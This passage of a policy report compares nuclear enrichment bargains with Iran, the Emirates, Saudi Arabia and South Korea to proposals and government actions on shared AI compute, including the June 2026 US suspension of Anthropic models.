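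A senior congressman later recounted that, after the 2015 agreement allowed enrichment in Iran, the Emirati ambassador in Washington told him America's friends would now want the same right. The Emirates have still not built an enrichment plant.

### What Saudi Arabia held out for

Like the Emirates, Saudi Arabia had no enrichment plant, wanted large reactors, and relied on the United States for much of its security. But it also has uranium deposits, and by 2018 the Carnegie Endowment was describing enrichment as one of the kingdom's long-term aims. Saudi Arabia refused requests from several American administrations to agree to the terms the Emirates had accepted.

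Saudi leaders have also openly linked their nuclear choices to Iran's. In 2018 Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman said that Saudi Arabia did not want a bomb but would develop one as soon as possible if Iran did. Governments almost never come this close to admitting an interest in latency. According to War on the Rocks, such promises to match Iran are a main source of American concern about a Saudi programme.

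The United States and Saudi Arabia concluded a group of agreements in November 2025, at least two of which concerned civil nuclear cooperation, according to Wired-Gov's *The US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2025). They signed the cooperation agreement itself on 22 July 2026. The Straits Times' *US, Saudi sign civil nuclear power deal* (2026) reports that it permits both enrichment and reprocessing, unlike the Emirati agreement, and bypasses stricter inspection rules. The two governments also signed a separate bilateral safeguards agreement (World Nuclear News' *Saudi Arabia, USA sign nuclear agreements* (2026)). Bronson, in *What the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal Means for Global Nonproliferation*, criticises what looks like a way around IAEA oversight and asks what precedent it sets.

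Permission to enrich would still leave Saudi Arabia some way from having a working plant. de Guzman (2026), in *U.S. Reaches Landmark Nuclear Deal With Saudi Arabia*, wrote only that the agreement could pave the way for enrichment, and that details were sparse. For latency, the most important detail is who would own and run a Saudi plant. In 2023 American and Israeli officials discussed an American-run plant on Saudi soil, which would be a black-box arrangement with Saudi Arabia as host. Such a plant would add less to Saudi latency than one built with transferred technology, though the machines would still be in the country.

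The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines could also be an obstacle. Since the group tightened them in 2011, members are supposed to export enrichment technology only to countries that have accepted the Additional Protocol or a comparable regional arrangement, and preferably on black-box terms. The guidelines are not legally binding, so the United States could disregard them, but it would then find it harder to hold other exporters to them.

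Trump sent the agreement to Congress in August, and the foreign affairs committees have 90 days after their summer recess to review it (Parks, 2026, *Trump pushes Saudi Arabia nuclear deal through to Congress*). Long breaks in the session, such as the one before the November elections, don't count toward the 90 days, so the review period had probably not ended by early December.

### South Korea's long wait

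South Korea renounced enrichment in a 1992 joint declaration with North Korea, in which each promised to have no enrichment or reprocessing plants. North Korea broke the promise and later tested nuclear weapons, while South Korea kept it apart from laboratory experiments, such as one in 2000 in which scientists used lasers to enrich a tiny amount of uranium without telling the IAEA.

South Korea also became one of the world's largest buyers of enrichment. More than 20 of its reactors use enriched fuel, and each needs about 125,000 SWU a year. The total is roughly 2.5 to 3 million SWU a year, close to the capacity of the Gronau plant. Of the four countries, only South Korea has enough domestic demand to keep a commercial-scale plant busy.

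South Korea's 2015 cooperation agreement with the United States neither allowed nor ruled out enrichment. South Korea may enrich American-supplied uranium to below 20% if the two governments first consult through a joint commission and the United States then agrees in writing. For a decade, Washington did not agree. Sheikh's *What Washington's Nuclear Gamble with Saudi Means* describes South Korea as having asked for enrichment rights for years and been refused on the basis of the gold standard.

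In November 2025, a joint fact sheet from Trump and President Lee Jae-myung declared American support for "the process that will lead to" civil enrichment and reprocessing in South Korea, in line with the 2015 agreement and American law. This is weaker than written consent to a particular plant. The fact sheet also backed South Korean nuclear-powered submarines, which will need enriched fuel and so complicate any promise to enrich only for power stations. Sheikh's description no longer matches the direction of American policy, but it is still correct that South Korea has no settled right to enrich.

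Two plans for a shared plant have come up. In August 2025 Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, the state reactor operator, and the trading company POSCO International signed a memorandum with the American enricher Centrus to explore investing in an expansion of its Ohio plant. In December 2025 Lee told reporters that Trump had proposed an equal partnership in enrichment after hearing that South Korea bought about 30% of its enriched uranium from Russia. Lee said the site was still open and that South Korea would prefer to have the plant at home. As with the Russian and Iranian proposals of 2005, the main difference is where the plant would be. An investment in Ohio would secure fuel and leave South Korea's nuclear latency almost unchanged, whereas an equal partnership at home would put a large plant in a country where polls regularly find about 70% support for national nuclear weapons.

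### Testing the five explanations

| | Iran | Emirates | Saudi Arabia | South Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment at the time of the main offer | Plant under construction, later running | None | None | None beyond laboratory work |
| Fuel demand | One power reactor from 2011 | Four reactors, planned from 2009 | None yet | More than 20 reactors |
| Relations with the United States | Hostile | Close partner | Close partner | Treaty ally |
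| Response to a limit on enrichment | Refused | Accepted a binding ban | Refused | Accepted for decades, then sought consent |
| Position in December 2026 | No agreement and no talks planned | Ban still in force | Agreement before Congress | American support for a process |

The claim of a legal right cannot explain why these governments answered differently, because Article IV gives all four the same right. The Emirates agreed by contract not to exercise it. Iran's insistence on the right is probably sincere, but it is also consistent with any of the other motives.

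The working fuel market is a better explanation, but only for some of the cases. It explains why the Emirates gave up so little by accepting, and why South Korea managed for decades without an enrichment plant. It does not explain Saudi Arabia, which could buy fuel as easily as the Emirates and has no reactor that needs it.

Distrust of suppliers fits Iran well, especially after 2018. It also explains one detail of the 2009 talks better than the latency explanation does. Iran was prepared to give up the uranium if the fuel arrived at the same time, so at least part of its objection was to the order of the steps. But Iran had less reason for distrust when it received the 2006 offer, because Russia was already under contract to fuel Bushehr. Distrust fits Saudi Arabia poorly, because a government that doubted America's reliability would be unlikely to ask America for help with an enrichment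 programme. South Korea worries about depending on Russia, and a share in an American plant would address that.

Resentment of unequal rules appears in three of the cases and also in the Emirati acceptance. The Emirates wrote equal treatment into their agreement. Saudi Arabia would not accept less than Iran has, and South Korea has long compared itself with Japan, which enriches and reprocesses with American consent. The Saudi agreement will make this resentment harder to manage, because the United States has now offered a country with no power reactors terms that it long denied to South Korea, an ally with more than 20.

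The most telling evidence for latency is what Iran would and would not trade. Over twenty years it has offered to lower enrichment levels, pause enrichment, dilute its uranium and accept inspectors, and in 2015 it gave up most of its stock, but it has never agreed to be without centrifuges permanently. This shows that Iran values the capability more than the fuel, but not whether it wants the capability for a weapon, for bargaining, for national pride or for some combination of these. Saudi Arabia's statements about matching Iran are more direct evidence, though they too could be partly meant to press Washington.

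The Emirates gave up a plant they did not have and had not planned, in return for reactors they wanted from a partner they trusted, whereas Iran would have had to close a programme on which it had already spent heavily and for which it had endured sanctions. Saudi Arabia is a more useful comparison, because it resembled the Emirates in most of these respects but answered differently. It was more openly concerned with matching Iran, and it was negotiating later, after the 2015 agreement had allowed Iran to enrich uranium. By then the Saudis had reason to think that Washington might give way if they waited, as it later did.

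### What larger samples add

The Congressional Research Service concludes that international efforts to restrict enrichment and reprocessing in the 1970s failed, but that many states still did not pursue them because the technology was difficult and expensive and the nuclear market had slumped. This historical judgement does not rest on a defined sample, but it suggests that most governments never face the choice Iran faced because the cost deters them first.

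Most statistical work studies the effects of having enrichment plants rather than why governments build them. In *Almost Nuclear* (2015), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach compiled a dataset of enrichment and reprocessing plants in some 30 countries from 1939 to 2012. They found that countries with such plants were less likely to become targets in military disputes. If that is right, the ability to make a bomb has security value even for a country that hasn't built one, and a fuel guarantee doesn't replace that value. But this effect doesn't prove that governments built the plants for security, and Iran's experience since June 2025 is a large exception to the pattern.

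Four cases are too few to tell which of the five explanations is right, especially since only one government accepted. The cases also influenced one another, since Saudi Arabia watched Iran, and the Emirates wrote a clause about their neighbours. All four governments bargained mainly with the United States, and their cases drew attention because enrichment was in dispute, so the sample leaves out the many countries that simply buy fuel. The cases can rule out simple claims, such as the idea that a sufficiently generous fuel offer will always work or that a country without a plant will always accept. They also suggest that giving up enrichment is easiest before a programme exists. The Emirates fit that pattern, as does South Korea's early restraint, but Saudi Arabia does not.

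Taiwan offers some support from outside the group. It accepted a binding ban on enrichment and reprocessing in its agreement with the United States, which took effect in 2014, and it depends on American protection even more than the Emirates do. If the Saudi agreement survives Congress, the Emirates can invoke their equal-treatment clause, and their decision will show whether they still think the 2009 bargain is worthwhile when a neighbour has obtained reactors without it.

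## Proposals for shared compute and how far the uranium comparison holds

Writers on AI have proposed versions of nearly every arrangement that governments tried or discussed for uranium. Comparing the two requires a rough match between the parts of AI and the parts of the fuel cycle. Developers train a model on a large group of chips, which can take months, and then run the finished model for users, a step called inference. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) compares a chip to a centrifuge, a data centre to an enrichment plant and a trained model to enriched uranium. On this comparison, a country that buys chips gets the means of production, while one that rents access to a model on someone else's chips gets something closer to fuel.

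### Promises of access

The most modest proposal is to reserve part of the world's existing computing capacity for developers in poorer countries at a subsidised price. The chips would stay with the companies that own them, mostly in rich countries, and users would give up nothing in return. Sastry and colleagues suggest this as a stopgap, because many poorer countries lack the electricity, water supply and specialists that large data centres need, and building them would take years.

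In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes a stricter bargain, the Secure Chips Agreement. Exporters would sell the most advanced AI chips in large quantities only to countries that regulate frontier AI (the largest and most capable models) and let a new international agency check that they do. Buyers would own the chips and keep them at home. They could still train frontier models under supervision, so they would give up secrecy and some regulatory freedom but no capability.

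Belfield's agreement follows Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which makes safeguards a condition of nuclear exports. Exporters of enrichment technology are more cautious, and their guidelines favour black-box terms even for inspected countries. The agreement would spread the equivalent of centrifuges to any country that accepted the rules. Belfield expects some resentment from large chip importers that did not yet have such regulation in 2024, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia.

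Sastry and colleagues also describe a "compute reserve", which resembles a fuel bank but has almost the opposite purpose. One or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market price, then resell or lease them at a rate that kept AI progress manageable. If a six-monthly review found progress too fast, for example, the reserve might release only half the chips customers had ordered. Buyers could no longer get the newest chips directly from the makers. The idea's main weakness is political, because the reserve's managers would control the pace of AI progress.

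### An allied project in the United States

Belfield's second proposal is a partnership in which the United States, its allies and the leading AI companies would pay for very large data centres and train frontier models together. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by American security agencies. Washington would make the decisions after consulting the others, much as it leads the F-35 fighter programme. Partners would use the models remotely or receive copies for licensed companies and agencies to run at home. Belfield compares the second option to a central enrichment plant that ships LEU to power stations under IAEA inspection.

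Eurodif and Angarsk are the closest matches among the uranium schemes, because the partners would pay for capacity in a country that already had the technology, and they could not outvote that country. But America's allies have more to bargain with than Eurodif's shareholders had. Dutch and Taiwanese companies make equipment and chips that the United States cannot yet replace. Belfield thinks the allies could threaten to use them in a project of their own, but doubts the threat would be fully credible, since the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China.

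The partnership would begin by adding a frontier developer. If it went well, chipmakers would sell their newest chips to it first, or only to it, and private developers would have to join or work with smaller models. Belfield expects this to reduce the number of frontier projects from perhaps four to perhaps one, without a treaty banning outside projects.

### Intelsat and a plan based on it

Intelsat, the organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, is a precedent from outside the nuclear field. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report from the AI research group Forethought, describes its history. The United States had the technology and money to build the network alone, but it chose to share because it wanted a Cold War propaganda victory and influence in developing countries, and a purely American system would have served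 those aims badly.

In 1964 the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia. Members invested capital and received satellite service, a return on their money and access to the technology. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1% at the start and never less than 50.5%. Important decisions also needed 12.5% of the vote from other members. Canada, Japan and Australia together held 8.5%, so at least some Europeans had to agree. On budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days, so Europe could delay these decisions but not block them for good. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the network reached every continent in 1969.

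The United States had promised to renegotiate in return for these favourable terms. The permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, capped the American vote at 40% and removed the American company that had managed the system. They also let members set up separate systems, which the interim agreements had not allowed. Intelsat then faced competition from domestic and regional systems, and later from fibre-optic cables. It became a private company in 2001.

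Intelsat is good evidence that a dominant country will share votes in a strategic technology if it gains politically by doing so. It gives little reason to expect members to keep a promise not to compete, because the rule against separate systems lasted less than ten years. Armed forces also kept their own satellites outside the organisation. Forethought acknowledges that advanced AI will matter much more militarily than satellites do, and that this would make sharing harder.

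Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) bases a draft treaty on the precedent. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The nine founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other founders would together hold 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing. Other governments and companies could buy the rest, but companies would get no votes.

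With its majority, the United States could decide most questions alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders, so the United States alone or any four founders together could block them.

Half the project's chips would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that using one would require six of them to agree. These measures are meant to stop a host country from seizing the project. The planners of 1946 hoped to reduce the same danger by spreading plants across several countries.

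Members would give up frontier training outside the project, which would initially mean any training run of more than 10^27 arithmetic operations that the project had not approved. Countries that stayed out but accepted the same limit would get cheap access to some models, a share of the profits and the right to trade in AI products. Countries that refused would lose all AI-related trade. The proposal therefore includes the renunciation condition that most sponsors of fuel guarantees had to drop, and adds a severe penalty for refusing it.

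The restraint would also apply only to those outside the project. The project would hire existing AI companies and fund training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. Forethought accepts that this would speed up AI development, in exchange for more control over when to stop.

### A partnership of "bridge powers"

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes that countries outside the United States and China build frontier models together. It calls them bridge powers, meaning countries that have talent, data and chips but too little of each to compete alone. In the October 2025 data it uses, the United States had computing capacity equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries together 79,000.

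Members would pool their chips, researchers and data, and the partnership would have a few main sites in different countries. Governments would oversee it but leave daily decisions to appointed managers, and members would probably share the models under licence. The blueprint does not require anyone to stop national projects or limit training, so the partnership would be an additional frontier developer.

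The motive is the same distrust of suppliers that appeared in the fuel debates. Abecassis and colleagues fear that American or Chinese providers could degrade or cut off access to their models, copy sensitive data or keep the best versions for themselves. But the partnership would still buy most of its chips from American companies, as though URENCO had bought its centrifuges from a competitor, so it would reduce dependence on foreign models but not on foreign chips. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible developer would push others to behave better as they competed for researchers. A new competitor could also make the others rush, and the blueprint includes no safeguard against that.

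### A ban under American and Chinese control

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest limits. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose researchers think AI far more capable than people could cause human extinction. Their draft treaty would ban any training run above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. Owners would keep their chips, but any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility. The United States and China would form the governing council, each with a veto. Members would give up new frontier models and some AI research but could keep using existing models. Countries outside the treaty would not get the chips.

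The Acheson–Lilienthal plan would have put enrichment plants under international ownership, but none of these proposals would do the same with every chip. The MIRI draft does copy the plan's most useful legal feature, which is that inspectors would not have to prove intent. It would treat an unapproved training run above the limit as an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer said about its purpose.

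The draft's figures allow a calculation like the one for breakout time. At full theoretical speed, 16 H100s perform 1.58 × 10^16 operations a second and would need two years to reach the banned level. A data centre with 100,000 H100s would need less than three hours, and it would reach even Forethought's limit, which is a thousand times higher, in about four months. Real training runs use chips less efficiently, so the true times would be longer, but a data centre large enough to serve many ordinary users could still break the rules quickly. Scher and colleagues recognise this problem. They estimate that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments dismantled the chips and the factories, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI.

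| Proposal | Owner of the chips | Location | Who decides on their use | What a member or user gives up | Effect on frontier developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserved capacity (Sastry and colleagues) | Present owners | Mostly rich countries | Users, within their share | Nothing | Almost none |
| Compute reserve (Sastry and colleagues) | One or more governments, until resale | Open | Managers of the reserve | Direct purchase of the newest chips | Slows or speeds all of them |
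| Secure Chips Agreement (Belfield) | Buyers | Buyers' countries | Owners, under approved regulation | Unsupervised frontier training | Puts them under supervision |
| Allied partnership (Belfield) | The partnership | United States | United States, after consultation | At first only money; later, equal access to new chips | Adds one, which may absorb the rest |
| Intelsat for AGI (Forethought) | The project | Half in the United States, half in other founding countries | Members, by weighted vote | Frontier training outside the project | Replaces rivals with one project |
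| Bridge-power partnership (Abecassis and colleagues) | Members, jointly | Several member countries | Governments and appointed managers | Contributions only | Adds one |
| MIRI draft treaty (Scher and colleagues) | Present owners | Monitored facilities | Owners, within limits set by the United States and China | New frontier models and some research | Stops them all |

### Why uranium seemed a good comparison

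Sastry and colleagues, a group that included Belfield, point out that enrichment and training both put a scarce, expensive input through a long, costly process that outsiders can monitor. Both can also be measured, enrichment in separative work units and training in number of operations. Large sites are hard to hide because they use so much power. Belfield estimates that a frontier data centre in 2030 might use 5 gigawatts, as much as the largest nuclear power stations produce.

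Chips may even be easier to control than nuclear equipment. Each of the dual-use items that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company. The main companies are in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so a few governments could enforce a rule. Sastry and colleagues admit, however, that customs officers cannot detect chips the way they detect nuclear material, because chips are not radioactive.

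This is a strong argument that governments could count and restrict chips, but it leaves open whether other countries would accept a shared arrangement. Concentrated supply could make them less willing, because a buyer of advanced chips has fewer alternatives than a utility buying enriched uranium, and so has more reason to fear a cut-off.

### Chips age, and remote access can end at once

LEU keeps for years, and the IAEA's bank can still release what it received in 2019. Advanced chips become outdated within a few years, and users need them continuously. A chip bank would therefore have to keep replacing its stock or reserve time on working machines that it could otherwise sell, which makes supply harder to guarantee. Sastry and colleagues suggest using reserved chips for graphics or low-risk AI projects until they are needed, to recover some of the cost.

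Because chips age, conditions on their supply are easier to enforce. Belfield notes that a country can't stay at the frontier with a stockpile, so exporters keep their influence over it. But Barnett (2026) warns in *The Closing Window* that governments might stockpile chips before a ban to escape it. Both can be right, because better algorithms keep reducing the computing needed to reach a given level of ability, by an estimated 3 to 60 times a year. Even at the lowest rate, training an equally able model five years later would take only about 1/240 of the computing. Old chips would be no use for competing with the leaders, but they could train a model that only the leaders could have built when the chips were new.

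Access to a remote model can also end much faster than a fuel supply. When a supplier stops deliveries, a reactor keeps running on the fuel in its core, and the utility may have more in storage. A government that relies on a foreign model loses it as soon as the provider closes the account. This makes sharing easier for the provider, which can punish misuse immediately and without an inspection, but it also makes a promise of access worth less to the customer than a promise of fuel. A country could protect itself by running a copy of the model on its own chips, but the provider would then lose most of its control.

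Remote control might also solve a problem that the uranium schemes never did, by letting partners switch off a joint data centre that its host had seized. Belfield describes chips that would stop working without a regularly renewed electronic certificate, but expects such features to take time to develop. Scher and colleagues think that current methods of checking chips remotely could probably be circumvented, and their treaty begins with inspectors on site. Kill switches would also create a new risk. If each of the nine governments founding Forethought's project could use them alone, any one could shut down data centres that the others depended on.

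### Trained models can be copied

A trained model is a file, so unlike a kilogram of LEU, it can be copied and held in several countries at once. The leading openly available models take up about one terabyte, according to Barnett, so a thief could carry one on a portable drive. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a small cluster. The nuclear field has no close equivalent to the theft of a finished model. After Khan stole centrifuge designs, Pakistan still had to build and run an enrichment plant.

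This makes sharing copies much harder to control. Even a departing member that had deleted its copies would struggle to prove it, so other governments could not be sure. Belfield adds that any licensed organisation would need monitoring in case it passed the model on or gave it dangerous abilities through further training, which is roughly equivalent to enriching LEU again. Once someone has published a dangerous model, controls on the chips used for training can do little about it. Sastry and colleagues consider this a significant limit of their comparison.

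Copying does make sharing cheaper, because one more country can receive a safe model without anyone else giving theirs up, and the main cost is the chips to run it. Remote access avoids most of the danger because the file stays with the provider, but the provider can suddenly cut the customer off. For each model it released, a shared AI project would have to choose between the danger of handing over the file and the risk of a cut-off. A fuel bank can avoid both risks, because LEU stored at a power station is out of the supplier's reach and still needs an enrichment plant before it can become a weapon.

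### No legal right, and no clear line

No treaty gives countries a right to compute in the way that Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty protects peaceful nuclear energy. This should make restraint somewhat easier to negotiate, because governments could not claim a treaty right to chips as some have claimed one to enrichment. But countries can resent unequal rules without having a treaty right. Belfield expects critics to accuse the Secure Chips Agreement, like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, of dividing countries into those that may have a dangerous capability and those that may not. Countries without chips would also have no legal claim on those that have them, so a bargain over compute would have to create obligations for both sides.

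Civil and dangerous uses are harder to separate for AI than for uranium, and this is probably the most serious obstacle to any scheme that calls for restraint. Inspectors can tell reactor fuel from weapons uranium by measuring its enrichment, but developers use the same chips and much the same training methods to build a model that helps doctors and one that helps attackers, and often a single model does both. Developers may not learn what a model can do until they have trained it.

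The proposals therefore limit the amount of computing, which is only a rough guide to danger. Scher and colleagues set their ban at 10^24 operations, less than some widely used models had already taken, because nobody knows where the danger begins. Forethought would allow a thousand times more. That gap is very large, even considering that the first limit is meant to stop progress and the second to reserve it for a single project. Any limit will also need to fall as algorithms improve, so members would be agreeing to restrictions that could tighten every year.

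### Criticism of nuclear analogies

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and collects the main objections to doing so. Critics point out that AI has uses across the economy, unlike nuclear weapons, which are a narrow class of military technology. They also note that private companies lead AI development, while governments controlled nuclear technology from the start, and that AI changes faster than international bodies can respond. Another objection is that governments disagree about how dangerous AI is, whereas the bombing of Hiroshima left little doubt about atomic weapons. Many of the works that discuss an "IAEA for AI" add that the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules.

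Hatz replies that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ, because people can take concepts such as deterrence from nuclear history, avoid repeating plans that failed, and discuss ambitious ideas more easily. The second reason is convincing, since it is worthwhile to learn why a nuclear scheme would not work for AI. The third is weaker. Statesmen once took international ownership seriously, which may help a proposal get a hearing but is not evidence that it would work. Hatz also left out works that made no recommendations for AI, which probably biased the sample towards writers who find the comparison helpful.

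Hatz's review summarises a warning from Boudreaux and colleagues that applies to the American-led plans. They conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and that rivals will not see a plan for AI as fair if it locks in one country's lead. Belfield's partnership would exclude China. Forethought would invite China to join, but only as a non-founding member of a project in which the United States held most of the votes.

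## What governments are doing about compute, and what the nuclear record predicts

Governments have not adopted any of these proposals. Since 2025 they have mostly built data centres at home, shared some publicly funded supercomputers, and bargained with the United States for chips and models.

Governments start from very unequal positions. The United States hosted about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in 2025 and the European Union less than 5%, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). Google holds about a quarter of the world total. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no large AI data centre known to be running. The biggest American technology companies will spend about $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of American GDP.

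### National and pooled programmes

Many governments now say they want "sovereign AI", meaning national control of the models, computing infrastructure and data a country relies on. Most of their own machines are small compared with the largest private ones. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) lists S$270 million (about US$200 million) for Singapore's National Supercomputing Centre and related training, and a public Japanese machine with 6,128 Nvidia H200 chips that opened in January 2025. By the end of 2025, OpenAI was running an estimated 100,000 newer chips at one site in Abilene, Texas.

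Europe has gone furthest in pooling compute. The EU and participating countries jointly fund supercomputers through a body called EuroHPC, and a network of 19 AI centres from Finland to Spain gives researchers and companies access to computing power. On 30 July 2026 the European Commission invited companies to bid for up to seven much larger "gigafactories". Each would have at least 100,000 advanced chips, and together they would more than double the EU's AI computing power, as McNeil (2026) reports in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories*. The EU and its member states would provide about €10 billion, and the Commission hopes private investors will add €20 billion.

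Only about €1 billion of the plan's €30 billion was firmly committed when bidding opened, according to Stan (2026), *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, and the chips will come from American companies. The Commission had received 76 expressions of interest by June 2025 but took another 13 months to open the bidding. Even if all the money arrives, it will equal about 5% of what the largest American companies are spending in 2026 alone. Each gigafactory would have roughly as many chips as Abilene had in December 2025.

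Canada is joining EuroHPC as part of a broader partnership with the EU (McLauchlan, 2026, *Canada to join European supercomputer program, collaborate on tech priorities*). Its policy combines capacity at home with coalitions on particular issues, as Canada's UN ambassador David Lametti explains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* (2026).

### American chips and their conditions

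In January 2025 the Biden administration published a rule that would have let 18 close partners buy advanced AI chips almost freely and would have capped sales to most other countries. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, two days before companies had to comply, and has since negotiated country by country.

The Gulf states obtained some of the largest deals. In May 2025 the United States and the Emirates agreed on a 5-gigawatt data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates promised to help finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the Emirates. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips each, provided they met security and reporting requirements. Washington's terms for Europe were looser. In a joint statement of August 2025, the EU said it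 intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips and to adopt security rules like the American ones to keep the technology from leaking to other countries.

The United States has also formed an alliance called Pax Silica to secure chip supply chains and counter China. Its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Israel, and India joined in February 2026, according to *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026).

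If chips are like centrifuges, Washington is selling its partners the means of production and supervising their use. None of these chip deals required the buyer to stop building at home. G42 came closest to renouncing something when it agreed to remove Chinese equipment before Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it in 2024. It gave up an alternative supplier but kept its ability to build. No government is widely known to have cancelled a national AI programme in return for promised access to compute, although such a bargain could be hidden in a wider trade deal.

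### The cut-off of June 2026

The clearest case of a government withholding a frontier model lasted 19 days. On 9 June 2026 the American developer Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models at the time. Three days later the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including the company's own employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to switch off both models for all customers, including Americans, to be sure of complying. Its older models remained available.

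The order cited national security without giving details. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It argued that the flaw was minor and that other public models could do the same things.

Users lost and regained access unequally. Some early testers, including the network company Cisco, kept a preview version of Mythos, while the EU's cybersecurity agency lost access (Constantin, *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, 2026). On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026), described as "trusted" American firms in Reuters' *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026). The US government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable was available worldwide again the next day (Bove, *Anthropic’s AI models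 are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026).

A 19-day gap in uranium deliveries would not have stopped a reactor, but users of the two models lost access immediately. The episode also shows how hard it would be to write a guarantee of access. The nuclear fuel reserves cover only political cut-offs, and the Group of 77 warned in 2009 that a supplier could disguise a political cut-off as something else. The American order may have been a real safety measure, but foreign customers could not check because Washington gave no detailed reasons.

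Foreign leaders responded by asking for access to American AI and promising to depend less on it. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, said the order showed the danger of relying on a few American providers (Gillies and Ma (2026)). President Emmanuel Macron of France called the order "strictly nationalist". He urged Trump not to keep the best AI at home, and said France would increase funding for its own industry in case cooperation failed (Newsday (2026)). Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed that the EU pool compute in a consortium with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

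At their summit that week, G7 leaders discussed giving a limited number of "trusted partners" access to American frontier models (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026, *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models*). Macron led those talks. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen also said that Europe and the United States had to be strong partners in AI (B.T., 2026, *G7-ledere lover tættere samarbejde om kunstig intelligens*). The leaders' statement promised closer cooperation, but the G7 has no formal powers, and the discussion produced no guarantee comparable to the nuclear ones.

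Britain had a separate dispute with Washington over early access to American models. The Trump administration had asked American developers not to share unreleased models with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests them for dangerous abilities. It reversed that request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

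Governments and companies have also cut off access to chips and cloud services. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. China has since put more money into its own chip industry, and in 2025 its regulators discouraged companies from buying some of the chips they could still get. In July 2025, after the EU sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft, Microsoft suspended its services to the company. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court.

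### Five predictions

The nuclear cases suggest how governments will respond to offers of shared compute. The predictions below are inferences from a few cases in another field, so each comes with an observation that would refute it.

| Prediction | What would refute it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Offers of access that require renunciation will attract mainly countries with no plans to build | Several governments that have funded frontier-scale data centres cancel them in return for guaranteed access | Fairly high |
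| Governments will accept reserves that have no such condition, but hardly use them | A reserve open to all eligible countries is mostly in use within two years | Low, except for emergency reserves |
| Joint ventures will form among countries that want capacity, and will leave it on members' soil | Several governments pay for a frontier-scale site in one country and build nothing comparable at home | Moderate |
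| Leading countries will not be the first to put their own frontier capacity under joint control | The United States or China gives other governments a binding vote over its leading developers before a rival does the same | High |
| Each cut-off will push buyers towards national capacity | After a cut-off lasting months, the affected governments buy more foreign access and do not expand their building plans | Moderate |

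### Offers that require renunciation

Countries that are already building enrichment plants are much less likely to agree to give up enrichment than countries with no plans to build. The Emirates accepted a binding ban when they had neither a plant nor plans for one, while Iran refused every offer that would have left it permanently without centrifuges. Having no plans does not guarantee acceptance, as Saudi Arabia showed, and most sponsors of fuel guarantees had to drop the condition that recipients renounce enrichment because even countries without plants objected. In AI, those already building now include the EU, Canada, Japan and the Gulf states.

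Cost is the best reason to expect a different result for compute. Pakistan and Brazil could afford small enrichment plants, and a small plant is enough for a bomb, whereas competing with the leading AI developers takes more than a small data centre, and the chips are outdated within a few years. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that even a 100-megawatt data centre, which is no longer large enough for frontier training, has a lifetime value of about $10 billion. A government whose AI programme is falling behind might gladly give it up in return for reliable access to better models, and it would not have to surrender a treaty right to do so.

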